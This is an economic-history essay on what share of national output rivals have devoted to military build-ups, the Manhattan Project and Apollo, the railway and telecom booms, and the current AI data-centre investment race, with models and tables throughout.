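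Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, expected the rivalry to last a very long time. He worried less about whether the country could spend 14 percent in a given year than about the effects of doing so for decades. He thought high taxes would discourage enterprise, deficits would cause inflation, and the government would respond with controls until the United States became a garrison state, a country organised around its military. He therefore regarded solvency as part of national security. His policy, the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper than matching the Soviet army man for man.

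Keyserling and Eisenhower were partly answering different questions. Keyserling was right about the capacity of the economy, which had already borne much more than 14 percent for a few years during the Second World War. Eisenhower's fear went untested because he and his successors never kept the share that high for long. Twenty years at 14 percent might have done little harm, or it might equally have slowed investment enough to leave the country weaker.

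In his book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues that Americans' long-standing suspicion of a powerful central government limited the share. Congress resisted high taxes, and proposals for universal military training failed. Business and its allies opposed plans for officials to direct industry, so the government bought most of its weapons from private companies. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States win, because they protected the growth and inventiveness of its economy while the Soviet Union exhausted itself.

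His account fits the pattern of American policy well. It is less clear how binding the limits were, because the same public accepted the draft, high tax rates and the 1950 build-up once a war had begun. Suspicion of the state may explain why Americans wanted a good reason before paying more, but we cannot infer from it how much they would have paid given a stronger reason.

### How large was the Soviet burden?

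Estimates of Soviet military spending range from a few percent of GNP to a quarter or more. In the 1980s the government published a defence budget of about 20 billion roubles a year, or roughly 3 percent of GNP, but hardly anyone abroad believed it. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev put the figure at about 77 billion roubles, closer to 9 percent. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated 15 to 17 percent for the same decade. Some Western critics of the CIA, and some Soviet officials after the archives began to open, thought the true figure was 20 to 25 percent or higher.

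The CIA's method shows how estimates could vary so widely. Its analysts counted Soviet soldiers, tanks and missiles, estimated what each would cost and converted the total into roubles. In 1976 they raised their estimate of the burden from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent because they had learned that Soviet factories were about half as efficient at making weapons as they had assumed. The estimate rose because the same weapons used up about twice the resources, not because the analysts had found any large hidden forces.

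Soviet officials set prices, so a rouble spent on a missile could represent a different amount of labour and material than a rouble spent on shoes. Researchers also had to decide whether to count military research, the space programme, civil defence, aid to allies and the spare capacity that civilian factories kept for wartime as defence spending. And they disagreed about the size of the economy. If defence used 15 units out of a GNP of 100, its share was 15 percent, but if GNP was only 75, its share was 20 percent.

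The safest estimate of Soviet military spending in the 1970s and 1980s is probably in the mid-teens as a percentage of national output, though it could be several points too high or too low. Even the low end of that range is well above the share the United States spent in those decades. The Soviet government maintained this spending for many years, which left less for consumers, but they could not vote the government out.

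### Richardson's arms-race model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, wanted to know why rival states sometimes keep adding to their arms and sometimes stop. He wrote down a simple model between the world wars. Let x and y be two countries' military spending. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are how fast each country's spending is changing. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. a and b measure how much cost restrains spending, an effect that grows as a country spends more. g and h are standing grievances, which push spending up even if the rival is unarmed.

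Spending stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. The second equation then gives y = (lx + h)/b, and putting this into the first gives

x = (kh + bg)/(ab − kl)

with y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl) by the same steps. The race settles at these levels if ab > kl, meaning that the combined drag of cost outweighs the combined reaction. If kl is larger than ab, spending grows without limit.

Suppose that a, b, g and h all equal 1. If the reaction coefficients k and l are both 0.5, each side's spending settles at 1.5/0.75 = 2. If they are both 0.8, it settles at 1.8/0.36 = 5, so a 60 percent stronger reaction makes spending two and a half times as large. At 0.9 spending settles at 10, and at 1 it never settles. Stronger reactions also amplify a threat shock. If one country's grievance permanently rises from 1 to 2, its spending settles 1.3 higher when the reactions are 0.5 and 2.8 higher when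 they are 0.8.

Races near the limit also take longer to settle. With reactions of 0.5, a race covers half the distance to its final level in about 1.4 units of time, compared with about 3.5 units at 0.8. In the early years, an observer might not be able to tell a race that will level off at a high point from one that will never level off.

In the model, neither government looks ahead, bargains or tries to deter the other. Richardson said that it described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The model also omits economic output, so nothing in it stops spending from passing 100 percent of GDP. It treats weapons as a single quantity, although a new kind of weapon can make old ones worthless. It also holds k, g and the other parameters constant, but the main event in American military spending after 1945 was a sudden change in them when North Korea attacked.

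Richardson's model fits the Cold War only loosely. During the 1970s the share of its economy that the United States spent on defense fell by roughly two-fifths while Soviet forces were growing, which is hard to reconcile with a strong American reaction to Soviet arms. The model is more useful for explaining why small changes in mutual fear can have large effects than for predicting how much a country will spend.

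### Present military spending and the case of Israel

Military spending takes a far smaller share of GDP today than it did in the early Cold War. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, puts the United States at 3.1 percent of GDP in 2025, China at an estimated 1.7 percent and Russia at an estimated 7.5 percent. China's spending rose by 62 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but its share stayed about the same because the economy grew too. American spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the defence budget. The rivalry between the United States and China has not yet led either country to devote an unusual share of its output to arms. If the United States returned to 14 percent, it would spend over $4 trillion a year at the present size of its economy.

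Ukraine spent an estimated 40 percent of its GDP on its military in 2025, the same order of magnitude as the great powers in the Second World War, while Russia fought the same war on less than a fifth of that share. The next highest shares in SIPRI's *World Military Expenditure 2025* (2026) are Algeria's, at 8.8 percent, and Israel's, at 7.8 percent. Algeria's spending is high partly because of its long dispute with Morocco over Western Sahara, which shows that a regional rivalry can help keep the share near 9 percent without a war between the two countries.

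Israel spent roughly 30 percent of its GDP on its military in the mid-1970s, after Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973, and was still spending around 20 percent a decade later. It was a democracy throughout, with contested elections and a change of government in 1977. So the American peak of 14 percent cannot be a general ceiling for democracies.

But Israel's circumstances were unusual. It had fought four wars in twenty-five years, and most of its citizens had just lived through an attack that seemed to threaten the country's survival. The United States also paid for many of the imported weapons with grants and loans, so Israel gave up a much smaller share of its own output than the headline figure suggests. Even so, growth slowed sharply after 1973, and by 1984 prices were rising by more than 400 percent a year. Defence spending was only one cause, but the government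 cut it as part of the programme that ended the inflation.

The Cold War level of military spending is best understood as what a rich democracy accepted when the danger was serious but distant. Such a country tolerated about 10 percent of national output for a decade, and 14 percent only during a limited war. Dictatorships at peace spent somewhat more, between 15 and 20 percent, because they could hold down consumption without public consent. Israel spent a larger share than any of them after a surprise attack by two neighbouring states. None of these countries reached 40 percent without a general war, and Israel, which came closest, did not pay for all of its military spending itself.

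## Sputnik, Apollo and the cost of a crash programme

The United States was already spending about 10 percent of its GDP on defence when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city, though the satellite was harmless. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite ended in an explosion on the launch pad, in front of television cameras. The Soviet Union had frightened Americans without attacking anyone, so the years after Sputnik are a good test of what a sudden threat can do by itself.

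### From Sputnik to the Moon decision

President Eisenhower did not share the alarm. Secret U-2 flights gave him reason to doubt that the Soviet missile force was large, though he couldn't say so without revealing the flights. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, which he had appointed before Sputnik, called for about $44 billion of extra defence spending over five years, or about 2 percent of GDP a year. Much of it was for fallout shelters. Paul Nitze, who had led the work on NSC-68, helped write the committee's report. Eisenhower turned most of the plan down. Defence spending as a share of GDP, which had jumped after the invasion of South Korea, did not rise after Sputnik.

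Sputnik led to two new agencies and an education law. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). That July Congress created NASA, a civilian space agency, mostly out of an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff. In September it passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1 billion over four years, or about 0.05 percent of GDP a year, for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. NASA's budget for fiscal year 1961 was $964 million, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. More than three years after Sputnik, the agency was receiving about 0.2 percent of GDP.

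Democrats accused Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union open up a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. Some official forecasts had predicted hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy enlarged the missile force anyway, but the economy grew faster than the defence budget.

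Kennedy took office in January 1961 without a firm plan to go to the Moon. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later Cuban exiles backed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy then asked his advisers whether the country could beat the Soviets to the Moon. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* notes that NASA could answer quickly because it had been considering a landing since 1959. A landing needed a much bigger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet lead would count for less. Kennedy put the goal to Congress on 25 May.

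Gagarin's flight and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion probably influenced the decision to go to the Moon more than Sputnik did. The decision also depended on a new president who wanted a visible victory and engineers who already had a project to propose to him.

### How large was Apollo?

The usual figure for peak spending on Apollo, the programme to land astronauts on the Moon, is 0.4 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives this figure, based on $3.0 billion of Apollo funding in 1966. NASA as a whole spent $5.9 billion that year, or 0.8 percent of GDP, which also covered science probes, weather satellites, aeronautics and the Gemini flights, on which astronauts practised for Apollo.

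Some of the difference comes from accounting. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* rebuilds the programme's costs from NASA's old budget documents and finds direct costs of $20.6 billion between 1960 and 1973, mostly for rockets and spacecraft. Launch sites, test facilities, staff and tracking stations brought the total to $25.8 billion, and Gemini and the robotic Moon missions brought it to $28 billion. The 0.4 percent figure seems to count only the direct costs. Including the rest, Apollo peaked at 0.5 percent of GDP in 1964, when NASA was spending most heavily on construction.

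The table compares Apollo with all of NASA. The figures for NASA's spending come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, and those for GDP come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*. Dreier's Apollo figures are for contracts NASA signed each year, which usually ran a little ahead of payments.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending, $ billion | NASA, % of federal spending | NASA, % of GDP | Apollo, % of GDP |
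|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Even the broadest count, which adds military satellites and other agencies' space work, comes to just over 1 percent of GDP in 1964.

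Apollo resembled a wartime programme more in its speed than in its size. Its yearly contracts grew more than tenfold between 1961 and 1964. In April 1962 Kennedy gave it the highest national priority rating, which let its contractors get scarce materials ahead of other buyers. NASA also promised many of them that it would cover their costs, whatever they turned out to be.

The rest of the economy hardly had to adjust to Apollo. Between 1962 and 1965, while NASA's spending quadrupled, the Defense Department's military spending fell from 8.8 to 7.1 percent of GDP, and total federal spending fell from 18.8 to 17.2 percent. Congress also cut income tax in 1964. GDP grew by $185 billion between 1962 and 1966, and the increase in NASA's spending was about 2.5 percent of that. Taxpayers paid for Apollo, but because the economy was growing, households didn't have to consume less than before.

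Total federal research spending better shows the wider response to Sputnik. According to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables*, it rose from 0.6 percent of GDP in 1957 to a peak of 2.2 percent in 1964. But the defence part more than doubled in 1959 alone, which looks more like a change in what officials counted as research than a doubling of the work. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* gives a lower peak of 1.86 percent, also in 1964. Even including the 1959 jump, research gained only about 1.6 percentage points of GDP in seven years, while defence had gained about 9 points in the three years after North Korea invaded the South.

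### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project also had top priority and cost little relative to the economy, although it took place during a general war. The Congressional Research Service puts its total cost at $2.2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the Second World War. At its peak, the project accounted for 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP.

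The Service dates that peak to 1946, which must be a mistake. A programme can take 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP in the same year only if federal spending is around 40 percent of GDP. That was true in 1944 and 1945, but by 1946 the government was rapidly cutting spending.

Cost barely restrained the Manhattan Project. The original estimate was $148 million, about a fifteenth of the eventual total. Physicists were unsure how best to make fuel for a bomb, so the army paid for both uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium production at Hanford in Washington State. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, persuaded Donald Nelson of the War Production Board to let him use the highest priority rating for materials. When copper was short, the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver to use instead of copper in electromagnets. In February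 1944 congressional leaders agreed to keep funding the project, though they knew almost nothing about it.

In 1944 the atomic bomb project was using less than 1 percent of American output, though it must have looked like far more from Oak Ridge. The physicist Niels Bohr had once said that nobody could build a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory, and that year he told Edward Teller that the Americans had done just that.

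The Manhattan Project also continued after its original purpose had gone. Scientists had proposed it because they feared a German bomb, but late in 1944 American investigators found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The army later used the bombs against Japan. Apollo's rival was also weaker than it appeared. Soviet leaders did not approve their own Moon landing programme until 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and the rocket they built for it failed on all four launches. Leaders can evidently start and continue a crash programme without an accurate picture of their rival.

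### Why crash programmes stay small

Crash programmes quickly run into limits that money cannot easily remove. They need people with rare skills, who take years to train. A government can hire engineers away from other work by paying more, but once most of the suitable people have joined, a bigger budget mostly raises wages. Crash programmes also need unusual sites. Hanford required a great deal of cold river water and electricity at a site far from any city, and Apollo required a launch site with open ocean to the east.

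Many of the steps also have to happen in order. NASA could not test a complete Moon rocket before its engines worked, or send astronauts to the Moon before it had tested the spacecraft closer to home. In November 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's crewed flights, wanted about $400 million more, a fifth of Apollo's funding for the year, to bring the landing forward by a few months. NASA's administrator, James Webb, opposed the idea, and Kennedy did not ask Congress for the money. The following year Holmes's successor, George Mueller, saved time more cheaply by deciding to test all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight instead of adding them one at a time. Money could not prevent every delay. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 21 months.

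The Planetary Society notes that development costs peak before a programme reaches its goal, because designing and testing rockets costs more than flying them. Apollo's spending therefore began to fall before its most famous achievements.

A single goal makes a crash programme easier to fund, but it also gives the government a reason to stop once the goal is met. In its 1974 budget proposal, NASA stated that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money for it. The Congressional Research Service compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", yet spending on energy research peaked at only 0.1 percent of GDP. The Service notes that energy officials had to pursue several goals that sometimes conflicted, and that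 private companies would have to want the results, whereas the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket.

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are citing a good precedent for urgency but a poor one for spending a large share of GDP.

### Did the public want to pay?

Most Americans did not think Apollo was worth the money. In May 1961, the month of Kennedy's speech, Gallup asked about spending $40 billion to send a man to the Moon, and 33 percent were in favour and 58 percent against, according to Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing*. That price was well above the eventual cost, and Gallup has found that mentioning cost lowers support for space exploration. But *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collected surveys from the whole decade and found that between 45 and 60 percent of Americans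 consistently thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority said Apollo had been worth its cost only in July 1969, at the time of the first landing, and that majority was just 53 percent.

According to Scientific American, many scientists considered human spaceflight expensive, dangerous and largely symbolic, and many military leaders wanted the resources for other things.

Launius concludes that the government went to the Moon for Cold War political reasons and that the public acquiesced. This seems right, and Apollo's small share of GDP helps explain why the public went along. A voter who thought Apollo was a waste could still vote for a president who supported it, because it cost so little compared with defence or pensions. The same voters might not have accepted a programme costing ten or twenty times as much.

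Acquiescence did not protect NASA's budget for long. Congress gave the agency $5.25 billion for fiscal year 1965 and $3.99 billion for 1969, a cut of about a third after inflation. Fiscal year 1969 ended on 30 June, three weeks before the first Moon landing. Some of the cut was normal for a project that had finished building its rockets. But politicians also refused to pay for what NASA wanted to do next. For 1967 the agency sought about $450 million for further missions using Apollo equipment and received $80 million.

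The Vietnam War and the new social programmes took priority over space in the budget. Between 1965 and 1968, yearly military spending rose by $32 billion, more than five times what NASA spent in its biggest year. In a Gallup poll taken a few days after the Moon landing, 53 percent of Americans opposed setting money aside to send astronauts to Mars, and 39 percent were in favour.

Comparing Apollo with Artemis, the current American programme to return to the Moon, gives a rough idea of how much rivalry with the Soviet Union added to Apollo's spending. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, compared with a projected $105 billion for Artemis. Rivalry does not explain the whole gap, because engineers now know far more about how to reach the Moon. Still, the government has chosen to spend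 much less even though the American economy is several times larger than in the 1960s.

### Could AI absorb more money?

Apollo would have had little use for 10 percent of GDP. AI might be different, because developers can keep improving their systems by using more computing power. Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that each tenfold increase in AI investment had so far produced enough revenue to justify it. He estimated that the cluster of chips used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost about $500 million, and that the resulting products were already earning billions a year. If this continued, he expected companies to keep building larger clusters. Worldwide AI investment would roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030. The 2030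 figure is about a quarter of present American GDP, though the spending would be spread over several countries.

The argument has some force. A second data centre adds computing power as soon as it opens, and several companies can build them at once, whereas a second Moon rocket would not have put anyone on the Moon much sooner. In this respect, spending on AI looks more like the Manhattan Project's fuel plants than its laboratory. The plants, at Oak Ridge and Hanford, took more than four-fifths of the project's money, while the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb, took about 4 percent. AI also has no single goal that would obviously complete the work, and private customers can pay for it, whereas Apollo depended on Congress every year.

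But AI investment can grow tenfold only a few times before it exceeds the whole economy. If it started at 0.5 percent of GDP, one tenfold increase would take it to 5 percent and a second to 50 percent, more than the share the United States spent on the Second World War. If each increase brought a similar improvement in capability, companies could afford only about two more improvements unless the economy grew much faster or computing became much cheaper. Each improvement would also have to bring in about ten times as much revenue as the one before.

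Aschenbrenner considered electricity the tightest constraint on building, since a new nuclear plant takes about a decade. He thought gas plants could fill the gap in around two years, given enough turbines and faster permits. The AI computing he forecast for 2030 would need as much electricity as the whole United States was producing when he wrote. He may be right that more money buys more capability, but companies would also have to keep expecting the next increase in spending to be profitable. They would then have to finish building before a competitor or a loss of confidence changed their minds.

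## The railway and telecom booms: how commercial rivalry overbuilds

In 1847 British investors, with almost no public money, put 6.7 percent of GDP into building railways, about eight times the share of US GDP that went to NASA at the height of Apollo. American telecom companies went through a similar but smaller boom in the late 1990s. In both booms, rival companies built alongside one another to win the same customers, and many investors lost heavily.

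### Britain's Railway Mania

The hope of profit set off the railway boom of the 1840s. An earlier boom, in the mid-1830s, had seemed to end in a crash, but the lines begun then went on to earn good profits. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that this experience misled investors in the 1840s. The economy grew strongly in 1843 and 1844, railway receipts rose, and most of the big companies raised their dividends.

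A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. During 1844 a Railway Board reviewed the proposals together and advised which would make a sensible national network. Parliament went against about a third of its recommendations (Campbell and Turner 2015, *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*), and the Board closed in July 1845. After that, MPs were more likely to judge each line without considering how many others would serve the same towns. That autumn promoters were preparing proposals for an estimated 1,263 new railways to submit in the next session.

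| | 1843 | 1844 | 1845 | 1846 | 1847 | 1848 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of railway authorised | 91 | 805 | 2,700 | 4,538 | 1,354 | – |
| Railway construction, % of GDP | – | – | – | 5.7 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

The mileage comes from Odlyzko, and the GDP shares come from the economic historian Brian Mitchell, whom Campbell and Turner cite. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, more than twice what Britain spent on its armed forces. The whole government budget was about £50 million. *The Times* had put earlier railway building at about £6 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of GDP, so the share probably rose by five or six percentage points within a few years.

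Estimates of the cumulative total vary more. Odlyzko's paper on the later boom of the 1860s puts it at 15 to 20 percent of a year's GDP, but his 2010 study compares the 1840s mania to spending perhaps $4 trillion in the American economy when it was written, or nearly 30 percent of GDP. Mitchell's figures for the three peak years alone add up to 17 percent, and companies were still building heavily in 1850, so the total was probably above 20 percent.

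Savers bought railway shares in instalments. Someone who took a £50 share might pay £5 at first and owe the other £45 whenever the company "called" for it. An investor with £50 could therefore take ten shares and owe another £450. Many buyers hoped to sell before the calls came. Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had started at £50 and risen to £120, but were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

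### Business stealing

A second railway between two towns can make money for its owners and still leave the country poorer. Suppose one line carries 100,000 passengers a year at £1 each, an extra passenger costs nothing to carry, and interest and upkeep cost £40,000 a year. A second company then builds an identical line. A few more people travel, and the two lines split the traffic.

| | One line | Two lines |
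|---|---|---|
| Passengers in total | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Fares per line | £100,000 | £55,000 |
| Cost per line | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Profit per line | £60,000 | £15,000 |
| Profit of all lines | £60,000 | £30,000 |

The second company makes £15,000, so it has reason to build. But 45,000 of its 55,000 passengers used to travel on the first line. If the 10,000 new passengers value their journeys at about the fare, the country spends £40,000 a year to gain journeys worth about £10,000. A fare war would help passengers mostly at the shareholders' expense, and the country would still be paying for the second line.

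Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this business stealing. In their model each firm pays a fixed cost to enter a market, all firms sell the same product, each sells less as others enter, and the price stays above the cost of making one more unit. With N firms in the market, the effect of one more on total welfare is approximately

W′(N) = π + N(P − c′)(dq/dN)

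π is the newcomer's profit, P is the price, c′ is the cost of one more unit, and dq/dN is the change in each existing firm's output, which is negative. In the railway example, the first term is £15,000 and the second is minus £45,000, a net loss of £30,000 a year. Firms keep entering until π falls to zero. At that point only the negative term remains, so too many firms have entered.

In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, the best number of firms is three, but seven enter. The loss is only 7.8 percent of the potential gains from the market, partly because more competition lowers the price. If the firms keep prices at the monopoly level, though, they keep entering until set-up costs have used up all the profit. Excess entry is less certain when firms offer different products, and too few may enter. For example, a second railway on another route may serve towns the first one missed, but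 its owners cannot collect the whole benefit in fares.

In the railway example, an established company might build the second line even if it would rather do without it. If it expects a rival to build the line, it earns £15,000 by waiting or £30,000 by building the line itself, provided this keeps the rival out. Campbell and Turner think many railway managers faced this choice and liken it to a prisoner's dilemma, because the companies might have done best if none had expanded, but each had reason to expand once the others did.

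To measure the competition, they used the 1843 and 1850 timetables to find the shortest route between every pair of stations. Then they removed each stretch of line in turn to see whether passengers could still get through. In 1843, 67 percent of stretches had no alternative. By 1850, only 18 percent of the same stretches had none. Some of this was not waste, because any denser network offers more alternative routes, and some of the alternatives belonged to the same company. If only other companies' lines are counted as alternatives, the established railways had a monopoly on 85 percent of their routes in 1843 and 66 percent in 1850.

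The companies most exposed to competition expanded the most, and in 1850 those with larger networks earned better returns. Campbell and Turner conclude that expanding was sensible for each company. The evidence on returns is thin because they had full profit figures for only 17 companies. The stronger companies may also have found it easier to expand.

Defensive building also cannot explain why people put money into hundreds of new companies, so rivalry explains the duplication better than it explains the investment. The history website Railway Mania attributes the boom mainly to investors who expected the industry's recent profits to last. Odlyzko goes further, arguing that they ignored reliable figures showing there would be too little traffic.

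### American telecoms, 1996 to 2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone markets in the United States to new competitors, just as the internet was spreading and new technology was letting optical cables carry far more data. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to these changes in regulation and technology.

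Forecasts of internet traffic were far too high. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days. It had grown about that fast for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was doubling roughly once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows more than 300,000-fold in five years, compared with 32-fold if it doubles every year. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, told a conference covered by Knowledge at Wharton that some people had expected infinite demand and tried to build for it.

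Companies also built for the same customers. A consultant told Gerena, a writer for the Richmond Fed's magazine, that each company in Washington, D.C., was laying fibre next to what another had put down the month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging up the streets.

Publicly traded telecom service companies raised their annual capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom*, puts peak spending at 1.2 percent of GDP, only 0.4 percentage points higher than before the boom. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, cited in Advisor Perspectives (2025), puts it at 1 percent.

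Equipment makers financed some of the demand for their own products by lending to young companies, in some cases without checking their credit (CNN Money, 2001). This arrangement, known as vendor finance, let a manufacturer record a sale before it knew whether the customer could pay. When the wireless carrier Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, it sued its supplier Lucent the same day for allegedly breaking their agreement.

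The surplus of fibre is hard to measure. Merrill Lynch estimated in March 2001 that American networks were using 3 percent of their capacity, and later put the figure for 2002 at 10.7 percent. One fibre maker objected in Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* that such averages hide busy periods. Companies also laid spare strands on purpose, because digging a second trench costs far more than the extra glass, so an idle strand was not necessarily a mistake. Falling prices are better evidence of a glut. In June 2001 Deseret News reported that a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million.

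### What stopped the building

Railway shares began to fall in the autumn of 1845, once investors saw how many lines promoters were planning. Construction kept rising for two more years because companies had their permits and could call on their shareholders for cash. Shareholders had to draw on savings or sell other shares to pay. Bad harvests then forced Britain to import food and pay for it in gold, and in October 1847 the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 8 percent. Spending on construction fell by about two percentage points of GDP the next year.

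Weak revenue took longer to show. During the 1840s the railways' mileage grew by 205 percent, but their passenger receipts grew by only 109 percent. Dividends fell from 7.0 percent of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7 percent at the end of 1850. Shares stayed low even after companies had stopped calling on shareholders for more capital, so poor profits probably did more lasting damage than the shortage of cash. Companies still finished many lines, because even a small return was better than leaving a railway half-built and earning nothing from it.

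The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent between June 1999 and May 2000. Technology shares fell that spring, and telecom companies that had counted on new loans to repay old ones could no longer borrow. Their customers were also paying much less for each unit of capacity. The industry's net income fell by about 80 percent in 2001, according to an estimate cited by the FDIC, the US deposit insurer.

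Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with $22.4 billion in assets, four times as much as any earlier telecom failure listed by the Los Angeles Times (2002). WorldCom followed in July and was several times larger. Worldwide, the industry had more than $1 trillion of debt, and Noam (2006) reports that its capital expenditure fell by half.

The wider damage was limited in both cases. Slok calls the American recession of 2001 the mildest since the Second World War. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) cites the economic historian William Quinn's view that a collapse does less harm when banks have stayed out of the boom, as they did in the 1840s.

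Later users got the networks cheaply. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country and great commercial failures. Many of their tracks, tunnels and bridges still carry passengers, as The Nightly's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* points out. In the 1990s, investors expected a surge in demand from television and music over the internet, according to the Dallas Fed (2002). That demand came, but too late for most of them. Business stealing is therefore less wasteful when a market is growing and the assets last, because the second line may eventually fill up.

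### Why the shares stayed in single digits

The largest private booms have taken between 1 and 7 percent of GDP a year. Kedrosky gives a peak of 6 percent for railroads, and Slok gives 6.6 percent for American housing in 2005. The housing figure includes ordinary house-building, and the housing boom was not a race for one prize. None of these booms came near the 14 percent of GDP that the United States spent on defence at the Korean War peak.

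A lack of rivalry does not seem to be the reason. Promoters in 1845 wanted to build far more railways than anyone could pay for, and companies had strong reasons to build because others were building. Contest models also predict that rivals will overspend, and *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds over-investment of about 50 percent in the present AI boom.

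The supply of finance limited railway spending. At 7 percent of GDP, railways took about half of all investment in Britain, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*, so total investment was only about 14 percent of GDP. Even if all other investment had stopped, railway spending could not have reached 40 percent of GDP unless households had saved far more or foreigners had lent on a huge scale.

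Market size limited telecom investment more than credit did. Lenders were generous until 2000, but the industry's output was only 2.2 percent of GDP in 2003, according to *A Failure to Communicate* (Pociask 2004). Investment at 1.2 percent of GDP was already more than half of that and could not have gone much higher without a far bigger market to pay for it.

Companies in a private boom have to offer investors a return, but wartime spending doesn't have to earn one. Three years of spending at 40 percent of GDP would total 120 percent of a year's GDP. To earn 10 percent a year on that, companies would need extra profits of 12 percent of GDP a year, before the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Investors might expect profits that large if they thought a technology would take over much of the economy's work, but they would still have to raise the money years before the profits arrived.

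## The AI data-centre race of 2023–2026: why companies spend and how much

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect their combined capital expenditure (capex) to reach $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about 2.2 percent of American GDP, nearly three times NASA's peak share but only a third of the share of British GDP that investors put into railways in 1847. The boom began after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies have spent mainly because they hope to profit and fear falling behind.

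| Year | Capex, $ billion | % of US GDP | Companies counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 65 | 0.3 | five |
| 2023 | about 165 | 0.6 | five |
| 2024 | about 250 | 0.9 | four |
| 2025 | about 430 | 1.4 | five |
| 2026 (company guidance) | 720–740 | 2.2 | four |
| 2027 (analysts' consensus) | over 1,000 | 3.1 | five |

The GDP shares for five companies come from Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. The dollar totals for four companies come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) or are calculated from its growth rates. The fifth company is Oracle, which Apollo (2026) also counts as a hyperscaler. Including it would add perhaps $60–80 billion to the 2026 total.

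Spending was still speeding up in the autumn of 2026. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion by July. In October Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* reports that suppliers had delivered some computing capacity late and that the company had not changed its mind. The four companies' capex of $720–740 billion is about four-fifths of what the United States spent on defence in 2025, which Apollo's *How Much Is $646 Billion?* puts at $917 billion.

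Not all of this spending is for AI. Of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51 billion was for its cloud business, and much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and deliveries. Some of the spending is also outside the United States. Microsoft said in early 2025 that more than half of its spending on AI data centres that year would be in the country.

### Three ways to state the share

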